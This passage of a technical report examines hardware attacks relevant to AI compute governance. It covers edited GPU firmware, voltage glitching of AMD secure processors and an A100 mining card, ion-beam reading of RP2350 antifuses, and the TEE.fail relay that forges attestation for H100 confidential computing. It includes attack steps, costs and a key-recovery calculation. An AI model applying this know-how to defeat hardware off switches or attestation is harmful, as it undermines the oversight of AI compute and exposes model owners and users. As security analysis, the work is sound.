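
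The tools did not enable edited firmware on Ampere or Ada cards, so TechPowerUp's headline that the signature lock was broken is only half true. The same cutoff after Turing appears in Nvidia's record of the flaw that let people generate valid microcode. This suggests that Nvidia strengthened its checks with Ampere, although there is no evidence that the tools used that flaw.

### Breaks published in 2025 and 2026

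The locks on newer generations have proved weaker than they seemed in 2023. In October 2026, a developer released three tools that run an edited VBIOS on RTX 30, 40 and 50 cards. TechSpot's *This mod lets Nvidia GeForce owners run a custom VBIOS* (2026) reports that the tools don't write to the card's flash chip, so the stored firmware remains genuine. The counterfeit Cisco switch's operating software was also altered only in memory.

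The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reported a firmware exploit that removes Nvidia's half-speed limit on some AI calculations on consumer cards. The exploit doubled the RTX 4090's peak rate for those calculations.

Two other breaks involve the chip inside the A100, which Nvidia also used in a mining card called the CMP 170HX. Nvidia limited the mining card to 8 GB of usable memory and disabled much of its computing power. In a September conference talk, *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) presented a way to unlock the card's full computing performance and 64 GB of memory.

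In November, Kate (2026) went further in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*. Kate used fault injection on the power supply to be able to blow any of the chip's fuses, and turned the card into effectively an 80 GB A100. It runs about 1.2 times as fast as a real A100, because Nvidia enables only 108 of the A100's processing units and Kate's cards have around 120 to 126 working ones. Kate also restored NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

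This is probably the closest public precedent for an attack on a data-centre accelerator by its owner. Manufacturers use fuses to set both product differences and security settings, so someone who can blow fuses at will can override a restriction that depends on them. But the disguise is imperfect, since Nvidia's monitoring software lists Kate's cards as "NVIDIA Graphics Device" rather than A100s.

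At a conference in December 2025, the researcher Amber Katze announced a complete break of secure boot on the Tegra X2, the X1's successor, according to Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026). Like the earlier attack, it requires physical access to a USB port. Temkin had believed that the X2 was free of the USB flaw.

### What carries over to Hopper and Blackwell

The Falcon flaws probably do not carry over directly to Hopper and Blackwell. In those generations, the FSP replaces the chain of Falcon programs that starts an Ampere GPU, and Nvidia's records of the two worst flaws list no generation later than Turing.

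The H100 also has a better signature scheme. The TSEC checked firmware with AES, which uses the same secret key to create a signature and to check it, so every console contained what an attacker needed to forge Nvidia's signature. The H100 checks its driver-supplied firmware with RSA, which requires only Nvidia's public key. Someone who read every secret in an H100 still could not sign new firmware, but they would have that card's device key.

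The H100 could also have an unpatchable flaw, because its FSP starts from ROM too. If that ROM contained a mistake like the Tegra X1's, every H100 already sold might have it permanently. Nvidia has not said whether it could correct the ROM on cards in use.

A mistake in how the FSP handles messages from the driver would be less serious. The FSP finishes its own secure boot before these messages arrive, so the faulty code would probably be in firmware that Nvidia can update. But an owner could try to reinstall the old version, whose signature would still be valid.

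An attacker who controlled the FSP would control more than startup. According to the Linux kernel documentation, software can use the FSP to read or change settings, including confidential computing mode, and some of these changes persist after a restart.

Fault injection is harder to assess. *I watched NVIDIA's security keynote* (jpeisach, 2025) summarises a talk in which Nvidia described newer defences, including protection against voltage glitches. Kate's attack succeeded on a chip from 2020, and nobody has publicly reported trying it on an H100.

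The RTX 50 series belongs to the Blackwell generation, so the VBIOS tools of October 2026 come closest to breaking a GPU that starts through the FSP. The tools may defeat one of the FSP's checks, or they may only change the VBIOS data after the checks have passed. Only defeating a check would be direct evidence of a weakness in the FSP.

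## Reading keys out of a chip: AMD's security processor and the RP2350

Kate's attack changed what an A100 could do without taking a key from it, but researchers have taken keys from other chips. One team used fault injection to extract the secrets from which AMD's server processors derive their attestation keys. Another used an ion beam to read the fuses of a cheap microcontroller, the RP2350. Neither chip is an AI accelerator, but both keep secrets in one-time-programmable memory on the die, as the H100 does with its device key.

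### How fault injection works

A processor's circuits store the results of their calculations at each tick of its clock. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if the voltage drops sharply for an instant, some results are not ready in time and the circuits store wrong values. The processor may then flip a bit, or misread or skip an instruction. A longer or deeper drop makes it crash, so the attacker looks for a drop that causes a single error and leaves everything else running.

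Security checks are good targets because they end in a yes-or-no decision. Even if nobody can break the signature scheme, the processor still has to compare two values and act on the result, and an error at that point can turn a rejection into an acceptance.

The same voltage drop does not have the same effect every time, so attackers automate their attempts and restart the device after each failure. If an attempt takes t seconds and succeeds with probability p, the average wait is:

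average wait = t / p

At three seconds per attempt and a 0.2% success rate, the attack takes an average of 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, to succeed. An owner can easily leave the equipment running that long.

Electromagnetic pulses, laser light, an unstable clock and extreme temperatures can also cause faults. Protecting the power supply therefore closes off only one method.

### The attack on AMD's server processors

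AMD's Epyc server processors contain a small separate core, the AMD Secure Processor, which acts as an on-die root of trust. It manages Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), AMD's form of confidential computing, which encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that only the Secure Processor can access. It also signs the attestation reports that customers rely on.

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked the first check AMD's security processor makes. Its ROM loads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the board, hashes the key and compares the hash with a value stored in the ROM. It then uses the key to check the rest of the firmware. The H100 almost certainly performs the same kind of key check, but Nvidia has not documented it.

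The researchers put their own public key in the flash and signed their firmware with the matching private key. The signature was valid for that key, so only the hash comparison could keep the firmware from running. They caused a voltage drop during the comparison, and in a small fraction of attempts the ROM accepted their key and ran their code.

They caused the drop by sending false instructions to the motherboard's voltage regulator, which normally receives its instructions from the processor. The equipment was mainly a microcontroller board for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. They did not need to open the chip or know how the ROM's code worked.

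Each new processor needed some preparation, because the right timing and depth of the drop varied. The researchers spent about half an hour on manual work and then ran an automated search, which produced its first success in less than six hours on every processor they tested. After that, each attempt took about three seconds. Their results with the final settings were:

| Processor | Generation | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
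|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 7281 | Zen 1 | 18,309 | 36 | 0.197% |
| Epyc 7272 | Zen 2 | 3,467 | 6 | 0.173% |
| Epyc 72F3 | Zen 3 | 4,653 | 6 | 0.129% |

The paper gives an average wait for a success of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3, though the counts in the table imply closer to 27 minutes for Zen 1. The averages are rough because the successes were unevenly spread over time and the team tested only one processor of each generation. Even at the slowest of these rates, an attacker could succeed many times a day.

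An earlier attack on Intel processors, VoltPillager, also used the voltage regulator, but it caused errors in the protected program. Buhren and colleagues explain that the security processor is a better target because it runs its first check as soon as the power comes on, so a crash delays the attacker by only a few seconds. A successful attack also works against any virtual machine, whatever software the customer runs, and exposes the processor's keys.

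AMD had encrypted some of the Secure Processor's firmware on Zen 3, which it had not done on the earlier generations. The researchers worked out the encryption scheme from the ROM of a Zen 2 processor, then used their attack to make the Zen 3 processor decrypt the key they needed.

### Forging reports with any Epyc processor

Once their code was running, the researchers could extract the secrets that each processor uses to compute its attestation keys. To prove it, they signed their paper's title with the keys and published the signatures, which anyone can check against public keys from AMD's servers.

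The researchers describe two ways to use this access against a cloud customer. In one, a dishonest employee attacks the machine that runs the customer's virtual machine. SEV's firmware includes debugging commands that decrypt a virtual machine's memory, but normally blocks them unless the customer has allowed debugging. The researchers removed this restriction on a Zen 2 system. The customer's attestation check would still pass, because the altered firmware does not change the measurement of the virtual machine. But the employee would need to install equipment in a data centre that may have access controls and round-the-clock surveillance.

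The other way is to buy an Epyc processor, extract its secrets in private, and use them to sign reports on any computer. The attacker needs no physical access to the customer's machine. The reports can contain any measurements the attacker chooses, and they pass verification because AMD's certificate for the signing key is genuine.

Cloud providers sometimes move a virtual machine from one server to another, and an attacker with a forged report can exploit this process to get the customer's data. In SEV-SNP, the newest version of SEV at the time, a helper called a migration agent can handle the move, and it receives a key that decrypts the customer's memory. The attacker uses the forged report to make the customer accept a malicious agent. The attacker also needs access to the provider's management software, which an administrator would have. For SEV-SNP, the paper demonstrates the theft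 of the keys but only describes the later steps.

AMD said the attack had little real-world importance because it required physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. Buhren replied that the attacker needs access to an Epyc processor, but not necessarily the one that holds the victim's data. AMD's argument is reasonable for the altered firmware, but it does not address the forged reports. AMD's case is slightly stronger for versions of SEV before SEV-SNP, because the stolen key has to come from the same generation of processor as the victim's, and the provider may have to certify the key first.

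### Why new firmware could not fix the chips

The fault occurs while the ROM is running, before the processor has loaded anything that AMD can update. The secrets are in fuses, so AMD cannot replace them either. Copied secrets remain useful for as long as people trust that processor.

AMD had already tried to limit the damage from stolen keys. The original SEV gave each processor one permanent attestation key, which AMD could not revoke. SEV-SNP introduced a key that depends on the firmware version, so customers can refuse keys from versions with known security holes.

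The calculation uses a chain of hashes. With a single version number from 0 to 255, a simplified form is:

S(v − 1) = SHA-384(S(v))

S(v) is the secret for version v, and the processor derives S(255), the top of the chain, from its fuses. Version 7 of the firmware can hash S(7) to get S(6), but it cannot work backwards to S(8). If an attacker exploits a bug in version 7 and steals S(7), AMD can release version 8, and the stolen secret will not produce the new key.

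The scheme fails against fault injection because the ROM reads the version number from the firmware file. AMD's signature normally stops anyone from changing the number, but the researchers had signed the file themselves. They set the number to 255, and the ROM returned secrets from the top of the chain, which let them compute the key for every version, including versions AMD had not yet written. The real scheme combines eight version numbers, four of them reserved for future use, but fails in the same way.

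Buhren and colleagues suggest replacing the version number with a hash of the firmware, as DICE does, so that the attacker's code would receive only a secret derived from its own hash. But even firmware changes unrelated to security would then produce a new key, and a processor could no longer compute keys for older versions when a customer needed them.

According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's attestation key already depends on its firmware measurements, so a false version number would probably not help an attacker there. Code with access to the device key could still get around this, and Nvidia has not published which H100 firmware has that access.

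### Defences against faults

A chip can watch its own power supply and shut down if the voltage drops suddenly. A 2020 patent application from Nvidia describes circuits in separately powered parts of a chip that monitor each other's voltage and raise an alarm. Buhren and colleagues consider the idea promising but warn that some voltage drops might cause errors without setting off a particular detector.

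They are less hopeful about authenticating the instructions that the voltage regulator receives, because the attacker owns the board and can replace the regulator. Moving the regulator onto the chip would be a stronger measure, but it would not stop electromagnetic pulses.

Programmers can also write ROM code that is harder to disrupt. The code can make each important comparison twice, or represent "yes" and "no" with values that differ in many bits, so that one flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. It can also count its own steps and stop if the count is wrong. These measures slow the code down and make a successful attack less likely, but not impossible. If a second check forced an attacker to cause two independent faults, each with a 0.2% chance, the combined chance would be 0.0004%. At three seconds per attempt, the average wait would grow from 25 minutes to almost nine days. A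 patient owner might still accept that wait, and the two faults may not be independent.

### faulTPM and AMD's response

Some of the same researchers later applied the method to AMD's Ryzen processors, which are common in desktops and laptops. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) targeted the TPM that the Secure Processor provides in firmware. This TPM stores its data, encrypted, in the motherboard's flash chip. The encryption keys come from a secret unique to each processor, so anyone who extracts that secret can decrypt everything the TPM protects.

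The equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for test probes that make soldering unnecessary. Once the researchers had some experience, they could attack a new device in two to three hours. They carried out the full attack on three systems, one with a Zen 2 processor and two with Zen 3. They do not report a success rate per attempt.

The researchers tested the result on BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. By default, BitLocker relies on the TPM alone to release the disk key, so they could decrypt the disk. Adding a PIN helps less than users might expect. After repeated failures, Windows has the TPM limit guesses to one every ten minutes, but an attacker who has decrypted the TPM's data can ignore this limit and test about a thousand PINs a second. The researchers estimate that a four-digit PIN would last half a second, compared with three and a half days on a separate TPM chip.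 A long passphrase would still protect the disk.

An attacker could also extract the secret before the victim receives the laptop. Later, they would only have to read the flash chip and run the decryption, which takes about 15 minutes.

Processors up to Zen 2 had a flaw that let the researchers recover the protected secret one byte at a time. AMD fixed the flaw in Zen 3, but this did not stop the attack. The researchers had Zen 3's cryptographic hardware use the secret for the first step of the TPM's calculation, then copied the output, which was all they needed for the later steps. The people who attacked Nvidia's TSEC had likewise gained a good deal from keys they could use but not read.

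AMD first said that physical attacks are typically outside the scope of a processor's security and that it was developing hardware protections for future products, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*. AMD's August 2023 security bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, rates the flaw as high severity and lists dozens of product lines based on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. It offers no firmware update and says that physical attacks are not part of the threat model for these products.

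AMD also says that manufacturers might be able to reduce the risk in computers that have a separate security controller, but it does not explain how. Such a controller could presumably check the flash chip before the processor starts, as the CEC1712 does on Nvidia's Ampere boards, and reject the altered firmware. This might protect a laptop from a hurried thief, but an owner with time could remove or replace the controller.

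### The RP2350 contest

Unlike AMD, Raspberry Pi, which makes small, inexpensive computers, invited people to attack its chip, the RP2350. It released the microcontroller in August 2024 with several defences against physical attack. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists glitch detectors, a coprocessor that helps software check itself, and startup code hardened against faults.

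Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the RP2350's fuses, and later doubled the prize and kept the contest open until the end of 2024. It also hired the security company Hextree to attack the chip outside the contest, so that it would have useful results even if nobody won, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* (2025). Four winners received $20,000 each. Halfacree, in *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest*, counts five successful attacks in all.

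Four of the attacks used fault injection:

- Aedan Cullen read the fuses and made the attack public in December 2024.
- Another attack made the chip start code that it had not verified, which bypassed secure boot completely.
- A third used two faults together to read secrets directly from the fuses.
- Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the chip's package and fired a brief laser pulse at the back of the silicon, a method chosen to avoid the glitch detectors.

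This is a poor result for the detectors, and it supports the warning from Buhren and colleagues that a detector may miss some kinds of fault. It is weak evidence about how well Nvidia's detectors work, because the RP2350 is a low-cost product and Nvidia can afford to spend far more on protecting a data-centre GPU.

Raspberry Pi has since revised the chip to include mitigations, according to the Chaos Computer Club conference abstract *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*. In July 2025, Raspberry Pi launched a second contest for attacks that infer a key from the chip's power use while it decrypts firmware. Almost six months later, nobody had won, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports, so the company made the task easier by switching off one of the defences.

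### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

In the fifth attack, a team from the security firm IOActive opened the chip and read the memory cells directly, without causing a fault. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*.

The RP2350 uses antifuses. An antifuse starts out as an insulator, unlike an ordinary fuse, which conducts electricity until the chip blows it. A high voltage punches a tiny conducting path through the antifuse. A cell holds a 1 if it has a path and a 0 if it doesn't.

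The insulating layer can be as thin as a nanometre, and the damage is too small for an ordinary electron microscope to show, so manufacturers had long described antifuses as highly secure. One supplier wrote that physical attacks could not realistically detect their state, and an academic review agreed. A more powerful microscope can image the damage, but only in a thin slice cut through the cell. A commercial laboratory quoted the team just over $3,000 per slice, and the team estimates that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars.

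Their own method is cheaper because it only needs to show where electric charge can escape, not the damage itself. A focused ion beam scans the surface and leaves positive charge on the metal contacts of the cells. If a cell holds a 1, the charge drains through the conducting path and the contact looks bright. If it holds a 0, the charge stays and the contact looks dark. Each image covers many cells, and the difference in brightness was large enough for software to read them reliably.

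The team first had to learn which physical cell corresponds to which address, so they wrote known patterns into two chips and compared the patterns with the images. This took about three days. After that, an attacker needs only one target chip, a day to prepare it and a few hours on the ion beam machine. In a test, the team read a section of 4,096 memory cells, in pairs, in about an hour, not counting most of the preparation.

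A focused ion beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university may rent one for about $200 an hour. The University of Washington charges another $165 an hour for staff assistance. At those rates, four hours with assistance would cost $1,460, excluding the day of preparation, the practice chips and the wages of people who know what to look for.

The paper does not give a success rate. It reports that one way of removing material from the chip turned every antifuse in the memory into a 1, which would have destroyed the secret, and the team avoided that technique afterwards. The attack always ruins the chip, so an attacker can try it only once on each target.

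### What the ion beam could not separate

The method also has a technical limit. In the RP2350, two cells share each metal contact, and the contact looks bright if either cell holds a 1. The attacker therefore learns the logical OR of two bits:

| First bit | Second bit | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Dark |
| 0 | 1 | Bright |
| 1 | 0 | Bright |
| 1 | 1 | Bright |

If the second cell is unused, it holds a 0, and the contact shows the first bit exactly. Zonenberg and colleagues think this will be common in real products. The RP2350 sets access permissions for a whole page of memory at a time, so a developer is likely to give a key its own page and leave the rest empty.

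If both cells hold random key bits, the attack is much less useful. On average, a quarter of the contacts are dark, which reveals the bits in both cells. Each of the other contacts leaves three possible values for the pair. For a 256-bit key, about 64 bits would be known, and each of the other 192 would be twice as likely to be a 1 as a 0. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to about 176 random bits, which is far too many to guess.

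Developers can protect the data better by storing the opposite value in the second cell of each pair. Every contact then looks bright, so the image does not reveal the stored values. The team recommends this as a quick measure for existing chips but does not expect it to last, because it was already considering several ways to read the two cells separately.

For new designs, they suggest encrypting stored secrets with circuits scattered among the chip's ordinary logic. An attacker can easily recognise a block of memory by its regular pattern, but would have to find the encryption circuit among millions of similar-looking gates. They also recommend giving each device its own key, as Nvidia does with the H100, although a single stolen key is enough to forge attestation reports.

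### Whether this would work on an H100

In the LessWrong discussion about off switches, Jonathan H of TamperSec cited the RP2350 experiment to support a broader claim that someone could modify the logic of a chip like the H100 for less than $1,000. The estimate assumes that a focused ion beam machine costs $100 to $350 an hour, that one modification takes less than an hour, and that preparing the chip takes about a day.

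The rental price is realistic, but the day of preparation is not a good guide to modifying an H100. It comes from Zonenberg's experiment, in which the team dissolved the package and ground away so much of the chip's wiring that it could no longer run. Someone who modifies an H100 presumably wants to use it afterwards, so they would have to reach the right spot, make the change, and reassemble the card without damaging anything important.

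The estimate also leaves out failures. If a card costs $25,000 and one modification in ten destroys it, the expected loss is $2,500 per attempt, more than the whole estimate. The estimate also omits the work of finding what to change. Nvidia does not publish the H100's layout, and the chip has about 80 billion transistors.

Other participants argued that modification would be far harder than Jonathan H suggested. One reported that people who had built chips at Apple and Intel expected it to be difficult even for a state. Another pointed out that a circuit for checking permissions takes up only a tiny part of a large chip, so a designer could spread many copies across it. An attacker would then have to disable them all. If each change had a 95% chance of leaving the chip working, the chance that it still worked after 20 changes would be about 36%.

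The argument for redundancy is good, but it concerns chips that might be designed in future. No public evidence shows that the H100 repeats its checks in this way. The repeated checks would also have to be separate, because if they all depended on the same fuse or signal, an attacker could change that instead. The participant who made the argument said the conclusion came from general principle, not specific knowledge of the technology.

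### Small features and the 3 nm claim

Sceptics also said that the transistors of a modern chip are too small and too deeply buried for an ion beam to alter without damaging those around them. Jonathan H answered that gallium beams can make changes as small as about 7 nanometres, and helium beams 1 to 2 nanometres, at three to five times the cost. Jonathan H would also attack from the back of the silicon, where most chips have no wiring or protection. Manufacturers are starting to put power wiring there, which could make this harder.

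In making this case, Jonathan H wrongly described the H100 as a product of TSMC's "3nm" process. Nvidia says the H100 uses TSMC's 4N process, which belongs to the earlier 5 nm family. These process names are brands and do not give the size of any particular feature. Correcting the mistake slightly weakens Jonathan H's case, since features on the older process are probably a little larger than the comment assumed.

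Published figures suggest that the beams are precise enough to be a concern, but with little room for error. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) gives a precision of 5 nanometres for a modern machine. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that neon beams have cut trenches as narrow as 14 nanometres. The comment puts the wires in the densest layer 24 nanometres apart, centre to centre, so a 14-nanometre trench would take up more than half of that spacing.

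Chip makers edit their own chips with ion beams, mostly to test a correction before they manufacture a new version. This shows that a modified chip can work. But the makers have the design files and know where to cut, and they usually need only a few working samples.

Designers can cover sensitive circuits with shield wires that set off an alarm when someone cuts them. *Defense-in-Depth* warns that an attacker with a good machine could get past the shield by working in the gaps between the wires or by building a detour around a wire before cutting it.

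### Reading a key and editing a circuit

Much of the disagreement disappears if one treats reading a key and editing a circuit as separate tasks:

| | Reading the device key | Editing the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chip have to work afterwards? | No | Yes |
| How many chips must the attacker open? | One, plus any for practice | Every chip they want to change |
| How hard is the target to find? | Easier, since memory has a regular pattern | Harder, since it is a few parts among billions |
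| Do repeated checks on the chip help? | No | Yes |
| What does the attacker gain? | The ability to sign false reports | A chip that ignores a rule |

An off switch on thousands of GPUs is therefore fairly safe from ion beams, at least in the near future. Even at one hour per chip, attacking 10,000 chips would take one machine almost 14 months of nonstop work, not counting preparation or failed attempts. Attestation is more exposed, because one successful attack on a single chip can be enough to defeat it.

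Zonenberg's team tested only one antifuse design, on a 40-nanometre process that was already old when Raspberry Pi chose it, so the RP2350 result does not show that the attack works on the H100. The team expects the same physics to apply to other antifuses. Fuse cells have to withstand a high voltage when the chip writes to them, so they have probably shrunk less than ordinary transistors, which would help an attacker. Nvidia has not published which kind of fuse holds the H100's device key, or whether the key is encrypted there.

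The AMD attack is a closer comparison for the H100 because Epyc processors are also large, expensive data-centre chips that start from ROM and derive their attestation keys from secrets in fuses. Zen 3 was AMD's newest generation when the researchers broke it. This kind of attack leaves the chip intact, so the attacker can try thousands of times on one card. The main unknown is how well Nvidia's ROM code and voltage detectors resist faults. The H100 came out a year after the AMD paper, and Nvidia had been working on detectors since at least 2020.

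Work on accelerators themselves is still limited. In *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) mention recent physical attacks on systems that run language models, but say that most, if not all, of these studies used ordinary chips. They consider attacks on more specialised hardware equally realistic. Other researchers have obtained processor attestation keys by watching memory traffic, which doesn't require inducing a fault or opening the chip.

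Kate's voltage attack on the A100 in November 2026 is the most relevant recent attempt on an accelerator. It did not produce a key that could sign a GPU's attestation report, because the A100 does not attest to its own firmware. To get such a key from an H100, an attacker would need to get past a newer root of trust and then reach the device key.

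## TEE.fail: a stolen processor key and a borrowed GPU report

An attacker who wants to pass an H100's attestation check may not need to take anything from an H100. A customer who rents one for confidential computing relies on two signed reports. The GPU signs one, and the server's main processor signs the other, which describes the virtual machine that controls the GPU. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that forges the processor's report and borrows the GPU's report from another computer. (TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", a general name for confidential-computing hardware.)

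The attack affects server processors from Intel and AMD. Intel's SGX protects a single program inside an "enclave", while its TDX protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

These processors encrypt data before sending it to the server's memory modules. Someone who fits an interposer between the processor and a module can record the traffic but sees only ciphertext.

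The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. With a fixed key K, the ciphertext C depends only on the physical address A and the data D:

C = E(K, A, D)

The memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value twice to one address produces the same ciphertext both times, although the ciphertext differs between addresses. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this determinism as a major root cause of the recent interposer attacks.

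Suppose a program stores numbers from 0 to 3 at one address. It first runs a public routine that writes 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, then writes three numbers that depend on a secret.

| Stage | Number written | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|
| Known routine | 0 | 7F |
| Known routine | 1 | 2C |
| Known routine | 2 | B1 |
| Known routine | 3 | 94 |
| Secret work | ? | B1 |
| Secret work | ? | 7F |
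| Secret work | ? | 94 |

The attacker looks up the last three ciphertexts in the first four rows and learns that the secret numbers are 2, 0 and 3. In binary these are 10, 00 and 11, so the attacker has six bits of the secret without breaking the encryption. If the calculation also included a counter that changed with every write, the last three ciphertexts would not match any in the first four rows.

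The method works best on data with few possible values. Cryptographic code, for example, often selects values from a small table based on a key. A hospital's patient notes, by contrast, would seldom repeat in a recognisable way.

### From repeated ciphertexts to Intel's key

Each Intel server processor has a device key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which Intel certifies. An Intel program running in an enclave uses the PCK to certify an attestation key, and a second Intel program signs reports with the attestation key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that SGX and TDX both depend on the first program, so one stolen PCK defeats both.

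The researchers stole a PCK by recording memory traffic while the processor made a single signature. Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme that picks a one-time secret number k for each signature and multiplies a public point on the curve by it. To save time, the program first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then fetches the entry that matches each group of a few bits in k. The researchers built a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table entries and looked up each fetched entry in it to recover k piece by piece.

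Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where:

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

Here z is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Rearranging the equation gives:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

With toy values n = 11, z = 4, r = 5 and s = 2, an attacker who learns that k = 3 can compute s·k − z = 2. The inverse of 5 modulo 11 is 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 and 45 mod 11 = 1. The private key is 9 × 2 mod 11 = 7. Without k, the equation has two unknowns and the attacker learns nothing useful from it.

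The machine was fully patched, and Intel's attestation system gave it the status "UpToDate". With the stolen PCK, the researchers certified their own attestation keys and could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. Even a customer who rejects machines with missing updates would have accepted these reports.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers got past Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but does not stop someone from reading the encrypted data on the memory wires. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, running inside a protected virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the customer's software, unlike the attestation secrets that Buhren and colleagues took from earlier AMD processors by fault injection.

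### Cost and access

Earlier work had put the cost of watching server memory this way at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, and they say a hobbyist could do the same.

The attacker needs physical access to fit the interposer, and full control of the operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, or 16 channels, before a server will run SGX or TDX, and the researchers' equipment could watch only one channel. They used the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel and to pace the protected program so that they recorded the right moment.

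A data centre's operator has both kinds of access, as does anyone who buys a server. Someone who only wants a key can extract it from their own machine at home.

### The relay from the verifier's side

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that an attacker can use extracted attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's GPU confidential computing. Those keys are Intel's, and the researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU.

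The Nvidia part of the attack works because the GPU's report was not bound to the virtual machine that presented it. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the customer's checks on a Hopper GPU, and none of them identifies the virtual machine that uses the GPU.

The processor's report normally fills this gap by showing that the virtual machine runs approved software, which the customer trusts to present only the report of the GPU it is using. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, the customer loses that assurance.

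Suppose a developer will release a model's decryption key only to a protected virtual machine with an H100. An attacker has an unprotected computer, a stolen PCK, and access to a genuine H100 elsewhere.

1. The developer's verifier sends the nonce 7316 to the attacker's computer and asks for both reports.
2. The attacker forwards 7316 to the machine with the genuine H100, which returns a correctly signed GPU report containing that number.
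3. The attacker writes a processor report that contains 7316, the measurement of the approved virtual machine, and a public key whose private half the attacker holds. The attacker signs it with an attestation key that the stolen PCK has certified.
4. The verifier checks the processor report. The certificates lead back to Intel, the status is up to date, and the measurement is the approved one.
5. The verifier checks the GPU report. It contains 7316, the certificates lead back to Nvidia, and the measurements match the reference values.
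6. The verifier encrypts the model's decryption key with the public key from the processor report and sends it. The attacker decrypts it and can run the model on any hardware.

Everything in the GPU report is true, so Nvidia would gain little by revoking that GPU's certificate. Intel would need to revoke the certificate for the stolen PCK, but would first have to find out which processor the key came from. The attacker could presumably rent the H100 from a cloud provider instead of owning it, because a customer can request a report with any nonce.

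### Which services the researchers broke

Chuang and colleagues tested the relay on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX. One hosts programming notebooks, and the other provides a chat interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer while their work ran without protection. The operator of such a chat service could therefore read users' prompts while showing them valid evidence that the prompts were protected.

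The researchers also attacked two blockchain systems. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum ecosystem, uses TDX to keep operators honest while they process millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Secret Network keeps one master key in the enclaves of all its validators. They watched the memory bus to extract one node's private key, which gave them the master key. This attack did not use the PCK, so better protection for Intel's two signing programs would not be enough.

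The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of the attack outside research.

### How TEE.fail differs from WireTap and Battering RAM

Two related attacks came out shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap, by some of the same researchers, relies on the same dictionary method. Battering RAM uses an interposer that interferes with memory traffic so that two addresses lead to the same location, which lets the attacker reach protected data through the second address.

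| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue, Synkhronix |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Records | Redirects | Records |
| Protection it defeats | SGX | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM is the cheapest of the three, since KU Leuven says its interposer costs less than 50 euros. It can also change data in memory, which a device that only records cannot do. According to The Hacker News (2025), it can read and write unencrypted data in Intel enclaves and insert a backdoor into a virtual machine on AMD systems.

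TEE.fail has the advantage of working on DDR5, the memory in current servers. This matters for AI because TDX needs DDR5 machines, and Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine, such as one provided by TDX. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM team had expected a DDR5 attack because the manufacturers had not fixed the underlying problem.

### The manufacturers' replies

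Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations.

In a separate notice about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) says its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel points out that it published this limit in 2021.

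The attack is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's white papers, whose threat model counts an interposer on the server's main memory as a basic attack that confidential computing should resist. The Intel or AMD processor encrypts that memory, not the GPU, so a customer who relies on Nvidia's description expects protection that neither processor maker claims to provide.

The processor makers' position is reasonable for some customers. If a hospital rents from a large cloud provider, an attacker has to get past guards and cameras, and the hospital has a contract it can enforce. Rezabek et al. (2026) describe this as the conventional arrangement, in which the parties who run the hardware are usually one company or have commercial agreements with each other.

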